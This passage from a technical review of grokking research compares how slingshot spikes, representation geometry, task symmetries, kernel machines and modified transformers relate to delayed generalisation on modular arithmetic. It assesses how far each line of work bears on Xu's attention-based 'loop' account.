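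Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the loss calculation so that the right answer's gradient no longer rounds to zero. This eliminated slingshots and made it possible to test whether they help. A transformer trained on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1 grokked earlier with the corrected loss in all five seeds and reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% for the standard loss. In a network trained on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% with the standard loss. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising, to 85%.

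Barron and colleagues found that slingshots can help in one setting, a network with layer normalisation before its output and no weight decay. Each spike then enlarges the weights without changing the scores, so later steps are smaller relative to the weights, as they would be with a lower learning rate. Thilak and colleagues trained without weight decay, which may be why slingshots looked so beneficial. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) treats the link between slingshots and grokking only as an empirical association.

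The corrected calculation also helps explain the effect of ε. With weight decay, a network's confidence stops growing when the right answer's score exceeds the others by about ln(1/ε). This margin is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, above the 16.6 at which 32-bit rounding sets in, and 16.1 for an ε of 10⁻⁷, just below it. Thilak and colleagues used no weight decay to stop the growth, but a larger ε would still have slowed it.

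Xu's instability stage is a single peak in C, which is calculated from W_Q and W_K. It is not a slingshot, which is a repeated spike in the training loss that begins in the output layer. Rounding could still have affected Xu's runs, which also used AdamW with λ = 1. Retraining them with the corrected loss would show whether C still peaks. A transformer that grokked with the corrected loss at λ = 0 would also provide a control without weight decay.

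In 2023, another group used instability much earlier in training to forecast grokking. They applied a Fourier transform to the learning curve of the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and found that certain slow oscillations signalled later grokking. Rounding probably doesn't explain these oscillations, because the scores are still small at that stage. The forecast is meant to spare researchers long runs that will never grok. It doesn't involve the attention weights, so it is no more evidence for the loop than slingshots are.

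### Alignment: representation and readout

Researchers also use "alignment" for several changes that accompany generalisation. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) divides each network into two parts: the readout, which is the final linear layer, and everything before it, which produces the representation. The paper studies addition modulo 113, the group S₅ and sparse parity, using transformers and fully connected networks, which have no attention.

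One way to measure the quality of a representation is to project it onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number at which flat boundaries can still separate the answers at least half the time. A low value means that the answers are easy to tell apart. In this study, the critical dimension fell throughout training, contrary to an earlier theory that representations hardly change until grokking begins. Roughly 20–80% of the total decrease for training data, and 5–50% for test data, came before test accuracy began to rise.

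The readout learned faster and favoured the training data. Chou and colleagues measured how well the representation steers updates of the readout towards the right answers. Before grokking, the representation steered these updates much better for training examples than for unseen ones, and the difference disappeared as the network generalised. The difference was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok.

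The representation changed differently in the two architectures. Chou and colleagues treated the vectors of all inputs with the same answer as a cloud. In the fully connected networks, the centres of the clouds became more aligned with one another and their axes less aligned, while the reverse happened in the transformers. Both kinds of network grokked, so an increase in either kind of alignment can't be a universal sign of generalisation. Only the size and dimension of the clouds fell in both.

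### Handwritten digits as a doubtful case

Chou and colleagues also re-examined the experiment in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The experiment multiplies the starting weights by more than four and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. During the long delay before generalisation, the representation got worse, as its critical dimension rose and a fresh linear classifier trained on it became less accurate. With normal starting weights and the full training set, both the decline and the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues concluded that the delayed generalisation was an artefact of a poorly adjusted readout on top of a deteriorating representation.

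Part of their case is weak. They compare the network's test accuracy of about 80% with the nearly 98% that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, can reach. But support vector machines typically reach 98% when trained on the full set, so the network's smaller number of training images probably explains some of the difference. The delay also disappears on MNIST under ordinary training, but this doesn't distinguish MNIST from arithmetic, where more data can also remove the delay. The stronger evidence is that the representation deteriorated on MNIST and improved on the other tasks.

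If they are right, grokking on images is weaker evidence that the phenomenon occurs widely. Training a transformer with the MNIST recipe would then also be a useful test of the loop, because it would show whether W_Q and W_K align even when the late rise in accuracy comes mainly from the readout.

### Task symmetry and falling dimension

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) proposed a different set of three stages: memorisation, acquiring the task's symmetries and geometric organisation. The symmetries of addition, for example, include a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Hwang and Park measured how much a network's predictions differ between inputs that should give the same answer. Their tasks included modular arithmetic, distances between points in a graph and comparisons such as "older than".

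Hwang and Park measured symmetry violations in 20 runs per task. Networks with violations below a certain level had perfect test accuracy and networks above it did not, although the boundary was not completely sharp. Some of this relationship is automatic, because a network that gives the right answer with certainty to both a + b and b + a cannot violate that symmetry. Their interventions are better evidence, because encouraging the symmetries during training made networks generalise earlier.

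Commutativity alone does not eliminate the delay between memorising and generalising. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, a fully connected network receives the sum of the vectors for *a* and *b*, so it treats a + b and b + a identically from the first step. It still took an average of 45,600 steps after memorising to generalise. Under Hwang and Park's account, that delay would have to be due to associativity or some other symmetry.

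Hwang and Park also find a different order of events from Xu. The network generalises while it acquires the symmetries, and its embeddings form an orderly, low-dimensional shape only afterwards, mainly because of weight decay. This is closer to the account in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, where weight decay maintains the spectral gap after grokking, than to the multi-task paper's claim that alignment comes first. They also trained a fully connected network on 80% of the addition table without weight decay, and it reached perfect test accuracy.

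In other experiments from 2026, researchers trained networks on modular addition, modular division and permutations. In every setting they tried, the dimensionality of the hidden representations collapsed before test accuracy rose. They then changed the dimensionality directly by adding a term to the loss, which in some settings made grokking up to 52 times faster. The effects were similar in transformers and fully connected networks.

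This seems to conflict with the results of Mehendale and Chopra, who saw the steepest compression after grokking and found that limiting the rank of a matrix could delay or prevent it. But they measured weights, not the vectors those weights produce, and they imposed a fixed limit from the start. Because the weights can keep changing after the representation has settled, the same network could compress its representation first and its weights later.

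Vectors can occupy few dimensions and still point in many different directions. Points on a circle, for example, lie in only two dimensions but spread out in every direction within that plane. *The Geometric Origin of Grokking* reports that pushing the vectors for different symbols apart also speeds up generalisation, and attributes grokking mainly to changes in the angles between them. A single dominant direction, as in Xu's alignment stage, would be more extreme compression than these studies require.

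### How a kernel machine groks

Models without query and key matrices provide a more basic test. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) showed that recursive feature machines, which are not neural networks and learn without gradient descent, grok modular arithmetic. They build on a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new example from its similarity to the training examples.

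For arithmetic modulo 61, the input is a list of 122 numbers. One of the first 61 is set to 1 to indicate *a*, one of the last 61 is set to 1 to indicate *b*, and the rest are zero. The similarity between two inputs x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²,

where M is a 122 × 122 matrix that begins as the identity. Training repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights on the training examples that fit all their answers exactly.
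2. At each training example, calculate how strongly each output would change if each input number changed slightly.
3. Multiply the resulting table of sensitivities by its own transpose, average over the training examples and take the matrix square root. The result is the new M.
4. Return to the first step and fit the data again, using the new M to measure similarity.

At the start, the similarity measure contains no information about arithmetic. The pair (3, 5) has similarity 4 to itself, 1 to (3, 9), with which it shares one number, and 0 to (7, 9), with which it shares none. The machine answers every training question correctly but has no useful way to compare 3 with 7. The second and third steps change M so that it emphasises the combinations of inputs that affect the answer.

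For about eight rounds, test accuracy stays near zero and test loss hardly changes. Test accuracy then rises sharply to 100%. Training accuracy is 100% and training loss is zero in every round, so neither predicts the rise.

M, however, changes steadily from the beginning. For addition and subtraction, the block of M that connects *a* to *b* develops stripes, because each entry comes to depend only on the difference between the two numbers, or only on their sum. Mallinar and colleagues measured how unequal the entries along each stripe were. This deviation fell almost linearly during the first ten rounds, while test accuracy was still flat. But they could measure this progress only because they already knew what the finished pattern looked like.

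They also tested whether the stripes are enough for generalisation. They transformed the inputs with random matrices that had the same striped structure, then trained an ordinary kernel machine, which never updates M. It generalised, and did better than the machines that learned their own stripes. The transformation also helped a fully connected neural network trained on 17.5% of the table. The network reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on the originals.

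Mallinar and colleagues conclude that no general explanation of grokking can rely on the size of a network's weights, the efficiency of its circuits or the choice of optimiser. This is right if "general" means covering every model that groks, but it doesn't rule out those causes in neural networks, because delayed generalisation may have different causes in different models. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can also occur in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

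### Two tasks, one matrix, two transitions

Mallinar and colleagues also trained a recursive feature machine on x + y and x² + y² modulo 61 at once, using 80% of the table and an extra input number to indicate the task. Accuracy rose in two separate jumps, one for each task. According to the text, addition generalised first, but the tasks are numbered in the opposite order in the plot's caption, so the order is uncertain.

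The two tasks share the matrix M, as the tasks in Xu's networks share W_Q and W_K, so a plot of M over time would also show one path, with two points where a task generalises. So Xu's finding that several tasks generalise along one path is not specific to attention.

The final M does not resemble Xu's alignment stage. Its striped structure makes the eigenvalues come in equal pairs, except those for directions that treat all numbers alike. Mallinar and colleagues also note that the learned features are not low-rank, even though a low-rank solution exists. This model can therefore generalise perfectly without one direction becoming dominant.

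### Steady progress and straight paths

The recursive feature machine makes hidden progress before its accuracy improves, but not every model does. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared a fully connected network trained on addition modulo 113 with a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, trained to classify 16 × 16 grids of tiny magnets as ordered or disordered. Enlarging the starting weights made both networks grok. During the delay before generalisation, the addition network gradually developed its frequencies, while the magnet network showed no sign of development.

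Networks trained with smaller starting weights learned without a long delay and ended up with the same features as networks that grokked, so a network doesn't need the delay to find this kind of solution. On addition, though, some of the networks with smaller starting weights encoded the features much more compactly.

Manning-Coe and colleagues also measured the path of training by how much the network's predictions changed from one point to the next. On both tasks, the path of a grokking network was approximately straight. This doesn't contradict Xu's loop, because the two results describe different quantities. A claim about the shape of the path therefore needs to specify the plane or the measure of distance.

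### Transformers against networks without attention

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compared a one-layer transformer with a four-layer fully connected network on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the table for training. All five seeds of each grokked. The transformer's delays after memorisation varied much more, from 30,000 to 76,000 steps, but its mean delay was only 1.11 times as long as the other network's. If attention were central to grokking, one might expect a larger difference.

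The transformer and the other network were trained with different settings, although the paper concludes that architecture matters little once the settings are matched. The transformer used AdamW and the other network used gradient descent with momentum, each with its own learning rate and weight decay. By the time they generalised, the transformer had received roughly seven times as much decay, allowing for momentum. An earlier comparison with different settings gave a ratio of 2.18. The similar delays show that networks without attention can grok just as readily, but they don't rule out an effect of attention on the timing.

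Other choices made a larger difference than attention. Replacing the smooth activation function GELU with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, lengthened the fully connected network's mean delay from 45,600 to 196,800 steps. With a different learning rate, weight decay and width, none of the five GELU networks grokked, but two of the five ReLU networks did. The paper reports that four-layer networks consistently fail to grok without extra stabilisation, yet the four-layer network in the architecture comparison grokked with every seed.

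### Removing the delay

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the transformer itself. One version keeps every vector that passes between layers at length one, so that the network can store information only in a vector's direction. It also limits the size of the output scores. Yildirim trained these "spherical" networks on addition modulo 113 with 30% of the table and ten seeds per setting. The table gives the mean number of epochs to generalise:

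| Network | η = 0.0001 | η = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, layer normalisation | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Standard, RMS normalisation | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Spherical, λ = 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Spherical, λ = 0 | 2,480 | 820 |

In the spherical networks, training and test accuracy rose together, so there was no separate period of memorisation. On multiplication, they reached 95% test accuracy about 13 times as fast as the standard networks. They still used a few frequencies to calculate the answer, as standard networks do. Yildirim argues that networks normally memorise by making vectors longer, which they are usually free to do. This fits theories that link the delay before generalisation to shrinking weights.

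The benefit depends on the task. On S₅, where the order of the two inputs matters, eight of ten standard networks with each type of normalisation grokked within 100,000 epochs, but none of the spherical networks did. They fitted the training data but stayed near chance on the rest. Yildirim concludes that the constraint suits the circular structure of modular arithmetic and does not help training in general.

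The spherical networks at λ = 0 would be good candidates for testing the loop without weight decay, because they have ordinary query and key matrices and generalise on addition with every seed.

Yildirim's second change is more damaging to the loop. It sets every attention score to zero, so each position receives equal attention whatever W_Q and W_K contain. With layer normalisation and λ = 1, all ten networks reached 100% test accuracy on addition. Yildirim also reports that the delay disappeared, though the published curves show only one seed. But the fully connected network in the architecture comparison also combined its inputs in a fixed way and had a long delay, so removing learned attention doesn't always remove the delay.

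Because of their design, the uniform-attention networks pass no gradient to W_Q or W_K, so only weight decay changes these weights. The spectral gap and C therefore both shrink towards zero, without a peak or an opening gap.

On S₅, standard networks with uniform attention reached about 99% test accuracy and were not noticeably faster than those with learned attention. These transformers generalise late while their query and key matrices only shrink. Xu could reply that the loop applies only to networks that use those matrices. That limit is reasonable, but the claim would then be about learned attention rather than grokking in general.

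### Restating the loop for any model

The commutator defect D is the easiest part of Xu's account to extend because the same definition works in fully connected and convolutional networks. It would not apply to recursive feature machines, which update M by a different rule.

Every matrix has singular values, so the spectral gap can also be defined for other models, but it is hard to choose a matrix and a gap that mean the same thing in each one. When the solution consists of circles, its singular values come in pairs, and the gap between the leading pair and the next pair is more informative than the gap within a pair. For other tasks, the natural grouping may be different or unknown.

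The matrix commutator needs two matrices that act on the same space. W_QᵀW_Q and W_KᵀW_K are a natural pair, unlike W_Q and W_K themselves. Both products act on the vectors that enter the attention layer, and their commutator is zero when they share an eigenbasis. Rotating the queries and keys together leaves this commutator unchanged, which removes one of the main objections to C.

A similar measure exists for models without attention. For a network whose first weight matrix is W₁, one could compute the commutator of W₁ᵀW₁ and the averaged sensitivity matrix that the recursive feature machine uses. Mallinar and colleagues found correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 between W₁ᵀW₁ and the square root of the sensitivity matrix in trained networks. For a recursive feature machine, one could compute the commutator of M from successive rounds. After correction for size, these commutators could show whether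 different models go through a similar period of misalignment before they generalise.

A general version of the loop would then predict that a leading group of directions separates from the rest, that misalignment peaks as this happens, and that generalisation follows. This is a new hypothesis, and Xu's plots of W_Q and W_K do not test it. The original causal claim, that generalisation depends on the query and key matrices aligning first, can apply only to models with learned attention.
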